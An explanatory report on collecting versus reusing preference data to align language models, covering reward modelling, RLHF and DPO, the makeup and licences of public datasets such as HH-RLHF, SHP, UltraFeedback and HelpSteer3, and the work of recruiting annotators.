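# Collecting tailored preference data or reusing public datasets to align language models

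## What is preference data, and what is the choice between collecting it and reusing it?

Preference data is a record of which of two responses to the same prompt somebody judged better. Developers use it to align language models, which means making their responses fit what people want. A model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then usually put it through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example responses, before training it on preferences. Imitation is a limited way to teach qualities such as tact or caution, because there is seldom one correct response to write out. Lambert adds in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

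A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which one was preferred. A collection of these pairs is a preference dataset, and a person who compares the responses is an annotator. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many models. Asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator chose GPT-4's answer.

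### One pair, two labels

Which response is better can depend on where the model will be used. Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a model for its help line, and a customer asks whether it is all right to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets. One response asks for the name on the box, tells the customer to hold off until then, and offers to bring in a pharmacist. The other explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and interferes with some common blood pressure tablets, suggests paracetamol as the usual safer choice, and recommends seeing a doctor before taking ibuprofen for more than a few days. The chain's annotators would probably choose the first response, since a pharmacist is available and the chain is responsible for any advice it gives without knowing the medicine. Annotators working on a general chatbot might well choose the second, because the chatbot has no pharmacist to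 hand over to and the first response doesn't answer the question.

Neither group has made a mistake. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, argue that a fact missing from the prompt could reverse many preference labels, perhaps most. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor. They link this to the poor agreement between annotators on ordinary pairs, which is about 65%, compared with 50% for random choices. They also had GPT-4 Turbo generate more than 20,000 examples in which every stated context has a counterpart that reverses the preference. Because they designed the examples to reverse, the dataset shows that a label can depend entirely on context, but not how often that happens in ordinary data.

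### From pairs to a trained model

To train on labels, developers need a rule that connects them to numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score and that the chance of one response winning depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

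Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. With scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the first response should win about 69 comparisons in 100. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt.

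A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers often make one by taking a pretrained language model, removing its last layer and adding a layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network to minimise the loss

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and the average runs over the dataset $D$. If the annotator chose the response with the score of 1.2, the loss on that pair is $-\log 0.69$, or about 0.37. If the annotator chose the other one, the loss is about 1.17, and the training step pushes the two scores toward the annotator's choice more than twice as hard.

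As Liu and colleagues point out, the basic model treats all annotators as if they shared one set of preferences. If 69 of 100 annotators pick one response and 31 pick the other, the fitted difference is 0.8, whether every annotator was unsure or two groups disagreed and were each quite certain. This matters for reuse because if a developer combines the pharmacy's labels with the general chatbot's and doesn't record which is which, the reward model learns a compromise that matches neither group's preferences.

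In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model stands in for the annotators. The language model in training, which the field calls the policy, writes responses to a stream of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimization, makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Unchecked, this process can drift toward responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Developers therefore maximise the expected score minus a penalty,

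$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

in which $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model (usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning), and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two have moved. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain the penalty partly by the data: it keeps the policy near the kind of responses on which the reward model is accurate.

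Their own method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does without a separate reward model. It starts from the penalised objective above, whose best policy has a known form: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the score gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the loss becomes

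$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each training step makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, and the push is strongest on pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. To reach the 0.69 of the earlier example with $\beta$ at 0.1, the policy has to shift the odds between the two responses by a factor of about 3,000 from the reference model's odds. This shift is spread over every word of both responses, so the change at each word can be small.

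RLHF and DPO use preference datasets differently. In RLHF, the policy keeps generating new responses during training, and a reward model trained on the dataset scores them, even though no annotator has seen them. In basic DPO, the policy learns only from the responses in the dataset, whichever model generated them. Rafailov and colleagues expected developers to want to reuse public datasets for DPO. When the model that generated the responses is unavailable, they advise first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses so that it more closely resembles that model.

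### The five parts of a preference dataset

Bespoke data means preference pairs that a developer collects for one application. A public dataset is one that anyone can download and train on. The two terms suggest a switch with two positions, but a preference dataset has at least five parts, and a developer can tailor any of them while taking the rest as found. For the pharmacy chain the options look like this:

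| Part | Tailored | Reused |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Questions that customers sent to the help line | Prompts from a public dataset |
| Responses | Drafts from the model the chain is training | Responses that other models wrote for the public dataset |
| Annotators | The chain's pharmacists, or its customers | Whoever labelled the public dataset |
| Instructions | The chain's rules on what a good answer does | A general request to pick the more helpful response |
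| Timing | New pairs whenever the model or the medical guidance changes | Whatever was current when the dataset came out |

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides preference data more coarsely, into annotations, prompts (which the paper calls instructions) and response pairs, and varies one at a time. Each had its own effect on a model's average score on general benchmarks. Choosing response pairs more carefully added 2.46 points, a better labelling method added 1.78, and better prompts added 1.07. Language models supplied all the labels, and none of the benchmarks tested a particular application, so the ranking may not hold for a help line.

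Real projects fall all along the range between collecting and reusing data. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where clinicians type in their own questions, see responses from two commercial models and vote for the better one. The prompts and annotators are highly tailored, but the responses come from models anyone can buy. By November 2025 the site had collected 1,571 votes. Only about a third of the questions resembled the factual recall questions on a medical exam, and most of the others were about topics such as choosing treatments, paperwork and talking to patients. Wu and colleagues built the site to rank models, but a vote for one response over another is also a preference pair.

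Other teams keep the prompts and replace the responses. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) takes prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, and changes which responses are compared. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) goes further. It keeps the UltraFeedback prompts, samples two new responses to each from the model being trained, and uses a small ranking model, PairRM, to choose the better one. It also relabels the original pairs with PairRM, so that a difference in annotator would not affect the comparison.

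Responses sampled in this way are on-policy data. In reinforcement learning, the term strictly means that the data for each update comes from the latest version of the policy. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use it more loosely, for pairs whose responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Most responses in public datasets come from unrelated models, which makes them off-policy. Lambert considers on-policy data particularly important for RLHF, though he concedes that the need for it is not well documented.

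Researchers can also keep both the prompts and the responses and redo only the labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gathered published pairs instead of generating responses, then relabelled and filtered them, on the view that existing public data still had untapped value.

Changing only the annotators can reverse which response preference data favors. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) showed 100 adults in Bangalore pairs of nearly identical chatbot transcripts. Both chatbots reached the same correct diagnosis, but one recommended the treatment in the clinical guidelines and the other recommended what local doctors often prescribe against the guidelines, such as antibiotics for a cold. Overall, 54% preferred the second chatbot, which is not statistically different from an even split. But among people with a university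 degree, 64% preferred the chatbot that followed the guidelines, compared with 28% of those whose schooling had ended by grade 12. Training a model on preferences from only one of these groups would therefore push it in the opposite direction from training it on preferences from the other.

The instructions given to annotators can reverse a label even when the responses stay the same. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, had the same response pairs labelled once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) found 3,552 pairs in that dataset in which the responses differed in severity of harm and the more helpful one was not the safer one. The instructions also determine what "chosen" and "rejected" mean. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety label goes to the safer response, even if both are unsafe. In a check reported in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*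 (2026), GPT-4o-mini classed 82.2% of the chosen responses as unsafe. The same check classed 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, as safe, since annotators there could reject a response merely for being less helpful. Anyone who takes "chosen" to mean safe and "rejected" to mean unsafe in either dataset will therefore train on many wrong labels.

Preference data goes out of date, which is what developers most easily overlook about it. "Jacob Zuma" was the right answer to "Who is the president of South Africa?" only until February 2018, and pharmacy guidance changes too. The responses in a dataset also become outdated, because an improved model makes different mistakes from the ones annotators compared a year earlier. A team that collects its own data can collect more later, as Meta did over 14 stages for Llama 2, but a public dataset stays the same unless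 somebody revises it.

Synthetic preference data, in which a language model supplies the labels and often the prompts and responses too, is best treated as a choice of annotator rather than a third option alongside collecting and reusing. The pharmacy chain could give a judge model its customers' questions, its own model's drafts and its own rules, which would tailor everything except the annotator. Or it could download UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4, and tailor nothing. Synthetic data is attractive because it is cheap. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a pair with a human label costs about $1.30 and a synthetic pair one to two cents.

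### The trade-off

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) write in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that developers would ideally spend the time and money to collect preference data for each application and have several annotators label it carefully, but that in practice "a select few publicly available preference datasets are often used". This ideal is an assumption that the paper doesn't test, since its experiments compare four public datasets and include no tailored one. Their description of common practice fits Lambert's report that collecting human preferences well can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and that many new teams use synthetic labels or ready-made reward models instead.

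Whether collecting tailored data is worthwhile depends on four measures. Cost is the simplest, and includes pay for annotators and for the staff who write instructions and check labels. Time includes the wait before training can start and the wait for each later correction. Representativeness is how closely the prompts and annotators match the people the application serves. A mismatch causes distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the inputs it receives in use.

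The fourth measure is how well the data reveals the preferences that matter to the application. A dataset can do well on the third measure and badly on this one. The pharmacy chain could get representative data by asking a cross-section of its own customers to choose between responses. But if those customers chose the way the less educated half of the Bangalore group did, the data would train the model to recommend antibiotics for a cold.

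## What do the public preference datasets contain, and how were they made?

The labels in public preference datasets come from hired annotators who compare responses under written instructions, from votes by a website's users, or from a language model. The source of the labels determines what "preferred" means, and a developer learns more from knowing it than from knowing the dataset's size.

Researchers often reuse the same few datasets. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) chose five that appear often in papers and on dataset hubs, including UltraFeedback, NVIDIA's HelpSteer and the data mix used to train Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In November 2026, Banerjee and colleagues were still training on HH-RLHF, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), HelpSteer3 and OpenAI's 2020 TL;DR summaries. A newer source is compar:IA, a French government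 website described in *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026).

| Dataset | Year | Size | Prompts | Responses | Labeller | Licence or main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR | 2020 | About 65,000 pairs | Reddit posts to summarise | Mostly OpenAI models | Hired contractors | Reddit users own the posts |
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | About 170,000 pairs | Crowdworkers' own messages | Anthropic models | The same crowdworkers | MIT |
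| SHP | 2023 | 385,563 pairs | Reddit posts | Reddit comments | Reddit voters | No agreement with Reddit |
| StackExchange Paired | 2023 | 10 to 100 million pairs | Users' questions | Users' answers | Site voters | CC BY-SA on the posts |
| Chatbot Arena conversations | 2023 | About 33,000 votes | Visitors' own | 20 models | The same visitors | Responses non-commercial |
| UltraFeedback | 2023 | About 64,000 prompts, four responses each | Other public datasets | 17 models | GPT-4 | MIT, but OpenAI's terms may apply |
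| PKU-SafeRLHF | 2024 | 83,400 pairs in the main file | Written for safety research | Llama-family models | Annotators | CC BY-NC (non-commercial) |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | 9,125 pairs | Mostly ShareGPT | Mostly NVIDIA models | 3 to 5 annotators per pair | CC BY |
| Tulu 3 mix (8B model) | 2024 | About 270,000 pairs | Public and new prompts | Many models, including Tulu 3 | Mostly GPT-4o | ODC-BY, plus some models' terms |
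| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | 40,476 pairs | WildChat and ShareGPT | 17 models | 3 to 5 annotators per pair | CC BY |
| compar:IA | 2024 onward | Over 250,000 votes | Visitors' own, 89% in French | 104 models | The same visitors | Etalab 2.0, but many responses barred from training |

Requests for information are the most common type of prompt in the general-purpose sets. Djuhera and colleagues had a language model sort the prompts by task, and it put 51% of HelpSteer, 49% of UltraFeedback and 38% of the Tulu 3 mix in that category. Maths made up 17% of the Tulu 3 mix. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning accounted for only 2% to 6% each across the datasets. The categories are so broad that questions about ibuprofen and the French Revolution both count as requests for information, so a large share doesn't mean that the prompts resemble those of a pharmacy help line.

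### Annotators working to instructions

The TL;DR annotators had the narrow task of choosing the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which covers open conversation, crowdworkers typed messages to a model and chose the more helpful of its two responses. In a separate part of the dataset, workers tried to provoke harmful responses, and the label records which response was less harmful. The workers marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that training reduces this to a plain choice between two responses.

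HH-RLHF also contains data from several rounds of collection, which corrects models from 2022. According to the community list *awesome llm human preference datasets*, one part has 52,000 helpfulness comparisons of responses that an earlier preference model had helped select. Another has 22,000 comparisons of responses from models that Anthropic updated weekly over five weeks.

For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues collected the separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness described earlier. They also labeled 265,000 question-and-answer pairs using 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity, so a developer can select only the examples of one kind of harm, such as dangerous medical advice. The main file has 83,400 rows, according to the Hugging Face page of PKU-Alignment, the research group that made the dataset.

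NVIDIA's HelpSteer series is an example of how publishers tightened their procedures. For the original HelpSteer in 2023, annotators had to pass a training course and trial assignments before joining. For HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA also collected three to five independent judgments of each pair and dropped pairs on which the annotators strongly disagreed. That dataset was narrow, with only 9,125 pairs, all in English, and no coding prompts.

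### HelpSteer3-Preference

The strongest recent public dataset with human labels is the successor described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). It has 18,638 general pairs, 4,918 on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), 8,857 on code and 8,063 in languages other than English. The code pairs cover 14 programming languages, led by Python at 38%. The multilingual pairs cover 13 languages, with Chinese at 30% and Korean, French and Spanish at about 10% each. The dataset doesn't cover combinations of these areas, such as coding questions asked in Korean.

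The prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT. The general and STEM prompts are from WildChat, a million conversations collected up to April 2024. The code and multilingual prompts are from ShareGPT, a smaller collection that users volunteered before April 2023. For each prompt, two different models from a pool of 17 wrote the responses.

More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI, a data vendor, supplied the annotators for the general, STEM and code pairs, and a second vendor, Translated, supplied those for the multilingual pairs. STEM annotators needed a relevant degree, code annotators needed experience as software engineers, and multilingual annotators had to be fluent in the language. Annotators could search the web to check facts but could not use language models. Code annotators had to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness,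 and multilingual annotators had to penalise responses in the wrong language.

Each annotator gave a score and a justification of one or two sentences:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| −3 | Response 1 is much better |
| −2 | Response 1 is better |
| −1 | Response 1 is slightly better |
| 1 | Response 2 is slightly better |
| 2 | Response 2 is better |
| 3 | Response 2 is much better |

The scale has no zero, so annotators had to prefer one response unless they marked neither as valid. Wang and colleagues removed any pair that even one annotator marked this way. For each remaining pair, they kept the three scores closest to one another, and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. They then averaged the three scores and rounded the result to a whole number.

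Suppose five annotators give −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2. The three closest scores are 1, 2 and 2, which average 1.67, so the published label is 2, meaning response 2 is better. The two annotators who clearly preferred response 1 have no effect on the label. Dropping the outlying scores removes careless answers, but it also removes genuine minority opinions and inflates the agreement the paper reports. Scores of −1, 1 and 1 average 0.33, which rounds to zero, a tie. The public files include such ties, but the team left them out when training reward models.

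To test the data, Wang and colleagues trained reward models starting from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They then measured how often each one gave the better of two responses the higher score:

| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, multilingual pairs only | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer3, general, STEM and code pairs | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3, all pairs | 78.5% | 68.9% |
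| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| Skywork-Preference | 73.6% | 64.9% |

RM-Bench covers chat, maths, code and safety, and JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. The paper reports a gain of about ten points over the best earlier published scores, which were 70.1% on RM-Bench and 64.3% on JudgeBench. Compared with the same starting model trained on HelpSteer2 data, the gain is about half as large. The two best scores also come from different reward models, each trained on part of the dataset. A model trained on the whole dataset beat one trained on HelpSteer2, which has less than a quarter as many pairs, by only 1.2 points on one benchmark and 0.3 on the other.

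Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result for the combined data partly to style. The reward model trained on the English pairs was right 84.6% of the time when both responses were short, but only 59.8% when the wrong response was the longer one. The multilingual reward model's accuracy fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%. A reward model trained only on the code pairs scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, probably because annotators preferred readable, well-commented code, whereas the benchmark measures only whether the code works. A company building a coding assistant might find the annotators' standard more useful.

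The reward models ranked differently when the team used them to train a language model. With the English reward model, Llama's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. With the multilingual one, which had done best on RM-Bench, the score rose only to 69.8. NVIDIA's previous reward model brought it to 80.7.

### Votes on websites

The preferences in SHP come from Reddit votes, which people did not cast to train a model. A user posts a question, others comment, and readers vote the comments up or down. A comment's score is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. An early comment has had longer to be seen and tends to collect more votes whatever its quality, so a higher score alone doesn't show that readers preferred one comment to another.

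Stanford researchers used a pair of comments only if the later one had the higher score. Suppose one comment is posted at nine o'clock and scores 40, and another is posted at noon and scores 55. The noon comment counts as preferred because it scored higher despite having three fewer hours of exposure. If the scores were reversed, the researchers would exclude the pair, since the earlier comment could have scored higher because of its quality or its extra exposure.

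One list of conditions on the dataset's web page reverses this rule, requiring the preferred comment to be written "no later than" the other. That condition would select the pairs that the rule is meant to exclude. It is evidently a mistake, because the page explains the rule correctly elsewhere and the data record how many seconds later the preferred comment appeared. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) also gives the rule with the later comment as the preferred one.

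The post must also be unedited text from before 2023, with no adult content and a score of at least 10. Each comment needs a score of at least 2, and neither can come from the person who asked, a moderator or a deleted account. The researchers chose 18 large forums where users value answers for being helpful and at least partly factual. Cooking, engineering and law are well covered, but the medical forum, AskDocs, supplies 7,219 pairs, less than 2% of the total.

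SHP's 385,563 preference pairs are not all independent, because one comment can appear in many pairs. A post with 50 comments could in principle yield 1,225 pairs. Stanford warns that a model can easily overfit because of this overlap, and suggests limiting the number of pairs from each post.

The timing rule also can't correct for herding. Reddit scores are public, and a high score attracts more upvotes, so a late comment that gets a few upvotes by chance may keep gaining more. Votes also don't measure accuracy. Most comments cite no source, and Stanford cautions that the preferred comment isn't necessarily more factual. A pharmacy chain that trained its model on AskDocs would be teaching it to give the kind of answers Reddit readers found convincing.

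Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, offers far more votes. *StackExchange Paired* matches a better-rated answer with a worse-rated one and takes at most ten pairs per question. Its published processing steps don't check which answer came first, so early answers may keep the advantage that Stanford tried to remove. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* combines Reddit and Stack Exchange data and has between one and ten million rows.

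In Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors type any prompt, read responses from two unnamed models, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both bad". *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) reports 32,980 comparisons in the 2023 release after duplicates are removed. The prompts come from real use, but visitors may judge responses by different criteria, such as accuracy or a friendly tone, and their votes don't show which they used.

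A newer collection, from the French site compar:IA, also consists of votes by website visitors. The site opened to the public in October 2024, and by February 2026 visitors had entered over 600,000 prompts and cast more than 250,000 votes. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, an earlier large release from the team behind Chatbot Arena, only about 1.5% of conversations were in French. compar:IA leans heavily toward education, since schools and universities use it widely, and science, technology and education make up 32% of its topics.

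The other collection is much more specialised. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (October 2026) introduces Arena Webdev Preferences, in which users asked two anonymous models to build a website and voted for the better result. The public part has 6,390 comparisons, each with both finished websites and a record of the steps each model took. To screen out hasty votes, the researchers included only users who spent between one and ten minutes trying out the sites, a kind of check that few other vote collections have.

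Some datasets also record who voted. HUMAINE, which *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyses, has 174,000 votes on 33 models, along with each voter's age, country, ethnicity and political affiliation. PRISM also links feedback to the people who gave it.

### Labels from a model

UltraFeedback used GPT-4 instead of human annotators to rate four responses to each prompt. To turn these ratings into preferences, developers usually pair the top-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Because the choice is random, the second response may be terrible in one pair and nearly as good as the first in another, yet both pairs carry the same label. *Tülu 3*, which announced the model of that name in late 2024, a year after UltraFeedback appeared, called the dataset "arguably still state-of-the-art" for preference tuning in open recipes.

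The Tulu 3 mix follows the same approach on a larger scale. GPT-4o rated most of the responses, some of which came from the Tulu model in training. For precise instruction following, the institute, known as Ai2, also made pairs by changing the prompt. For example, if the original prompt asks for a list of side effects in under 50 words, a developer changes the limit to 200 words, has a model respond to the changed prompt, and uses that response as the rejected one for the original prompt. The label costs almost nothing, but it shows only whether a response obeys the stated limit.

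### Why the stock is thin and ages

Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In his lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, he instead says "very few" have, and names the HelpSteer datasets as the best examples. HelpSteer3-Preference comes close, since NVIDIA published the pairs, the annotators' guidelines and the filtering rules.

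Contracts are one reason for the shortage. Lambert writes that data vendors' default terms often forbid buyers to publish the data they bought. Djuhera and colleagues add that the developers of closed models keep their preference pairs secret, often for licensing reasons or to protect intellectual property.

Much of the public data is also recycled. Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference both combine selections from earlier datasets, including HelpSteer2. UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 all include prompts from ShareGPT. A developer who merges several public datasets for variety may therefore get prompts from the same early ChatGPT users several times.

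Newer datasets tend to be narrower. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists preference datasets by release date, and three of its entries from 2025 cover only writing. One of these, LitBench, takes its labels from social media upvotes, much as SHP does.

Even HelpSteer3 is already dated. Its responses came from models that were popular in August 2024, such as Gemma 2 and Phi 3, and its multilingual prompts are more than three years old. Wang and colleagues suspect that people asked ChatGPT easier questions in those languages then because they expected less of it. If so, the pairs provide little information about the harder questions that people ask now.

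### Legal limits on reuse

Anyone can download these datasets, but that doesn't give a company the right to train a commercial product on them. Stanford collected SHP under Reddit's rules for automated access, without any agreement with Reddit. Under those rules, the people who wrote the posts still own them, and the only licence granted is a revocable one to "copy and display" them. Stanford takes no responsibility for what others do with the data, so a company has to judge the risk itself.

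According to the *Stack Exchange data dump*, Stack Exchange posts are licensed under Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike, in one of three versions depending on when the user posted. Anyone who redistributes the material must credit the writers and share adaptations on the same terms. Crediting the writers of millions of answers is a burden, and it is unsettled whether a trained model counts as an adaptation. StackExchange Paired lists no licence of its own in its metadata.

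OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, and Wang and colleagues warn that this can limit commercial use of datasets with GPT-4 labels. They compare nine general-purpose datasets and mark five as free for commercial use: HH-RLHF, Open Assistant and the three HelpSteer datasets. These five are the only ones whose labels come entirely from people. NVIDIA made the HelpSteer datasets and so has an interest in this comparison, but the permissive licences on all five support it.

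To avoid these terms, NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 team kept only the users' messages from ShareGPT and WildChat, whose conversations contain ChatGPT's replies, and had other models write new replies in between. This occasionally made a conversation unnatural, but the team read about a hundred conversations and found the problem was rare. The team also needed a contract with Mistral to publish responses from two of the models, Codestral and Mistral Large 2, under an open licence.

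compar:IA shows how an open licence can cover less than it seems to. Termignon and colleagues publish the data under Etalab 2.0, the French government's standard open licence, but developers may use responses from proprietary models, and from some open ones, only for analysis and evaluation. Of the site's 104 models, 29 are proprietary. DPO needs both responses in a pair, so if the site chose its models at random, only about half of the pairs would be free of proprietary text. A developer could reuse the prompts with new responses, but would then have to collect new labels too.

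Restrictions on a dataset can also apply to models trained on it. Featherless, a company that hosts open models, notes that a version of Tulu 3 is subject to extra terms from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen because of the datasets used to train it. A company that starts from such a model has to check those terms even if it never downloads the preference data.

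## What does collecting tailored preference data involve, and what does it cost in money and time?

A developer that collects its own preference data avoids most of these licensing problems but must do all the work that the publishers of public datasets did. It has to find prompts, write instructions, hire and test annotators, run a model that generates responses for them to judge, and check the results. Companies seldom describe this work fully. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the documentation of six model families, including GPT, Claude and Llama, and found little about how their developers select and train annotators.

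One of the best-documented collections is still an early one, the data OpenAI made for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made it. OpenAI also published its full instructions to annotators and later deleted them, but Lambert recovered a copy and put it online.

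### Prompts and instructions

OpenAI took most of its prompts from people trying out early InstructGPT models on the Playground, a web page for testing its models. It repeatedly notified them that it might train on what they typed. OpenAI left out prompts from customers' live products, removed near-duplicates, kept at most 200 prompts per user, and filtered personal information out of the training set. It also put each user's prompts entirely in either the training data or the test data, so that the test measured how well the model served new users.

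An application that hasn't launched has no such prompts. OpenAI had a similar problem at first, because people rarely typed instructions to the original GPT-3. OpenAI therefore asked annotators to write prompts, some based on the uses people had described when they joined the waiting list. Annotators wrote 6,623 of the 33,207 prompts in the reward model's training set, and customers wrote the rest. A pharmacy chain with no help line yet could ask its counter staff to write down the questions they hear.

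The instructions have to specify what annotators should do when two goals conflict. While collecting training data, OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. But they could still prefer a much more helpful response that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. Nearly every question on a pharmacy help line is medical, so this exception would almost never apply, and the chain would need its own rule for when an answer is too cautious to be useful.

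OpenAI revised its annotator instructions during the project as it found confusing passages and worked out what it wanted to measure. At one stage annotators had to mark whether a response was "potentially harmful". The team dropped that question because it required too much guessing about how somebody would use the response, and asked narrower ones, such as whether the response would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. Labels collected before and after such a change follow different rules, so a developer should record which version of the instructions each annotator used.

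### Recruiting and testing annotators

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked responses, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement with its own researchers on flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. It kept the group small so that researchers could stay in close contact with the annotators, who asked about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

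The effect of the screening is hard to judge. The screened annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a second group that OpenAI hired from the same vendors without the test. But the test largely measured sensitivity to harmful content, which agreement between annotators doesn't measure.

Simple tasks allow a cheaper check. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, researchers recruited graduates on Prolific, a site for finding research participants. Candidates had to judge at least nine of ten pairs correctly, and the researchers chose pairs with an obvious winner. Such a test screens out careless people but can't identify experts. The pharmacy chain would do better to test candidates on difficult pairs that its senior pharmacists had already discussed and settled.

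A small share of the workers hired can also produce most of the data. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses from Anthropic's models, and about 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the conversations. A developer that wants a wider range of judgments has to limit how much each person can do.

### Serving the responses

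OpenAI showed annotators between four and nine responses to each prompt and asked them to rank the whole set. A ranking of $K$ responses contains

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The saving in reading time is large, since an annotator who saw those 36 pairs separately would have to read 72 responses. The 33,207 training prompts would yield somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs in this way.

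As in SHP, these pairs overlap, so they contain less information than the same number of independent pairs would. When OpenAI shuffled them together, a single pass through the data made the reward model overfit. The team solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt at the same time. For budgeting, the number of prompts is therefore a better guide than the number of pairs to how much a model will learn from the data.

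Conversations are harder to collect than single questions. The annotator picks a response and then writes the next message, so the model has to respond live whenever annotators are working. Lambert raises a question inspired by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the responses. That person may favour a response that flatters them. But a second annotator can't easily judge the responses at every turn, so a developer that separates the two jobs largely has to give up collecting long conversations.

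### The pilot, and what agreement means

In a pilot, several annotators label the same small batch so that the developer can find problems before paying for the rest. One such problem is that annotators can judge texts very differently from the developer. For an earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI gave Scale AI written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. When choosing the best of four texts, the researchers and Scale's annotators agreed 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Agreement this low made it hard to tell whether an annotator was careless or the choice was difficult.

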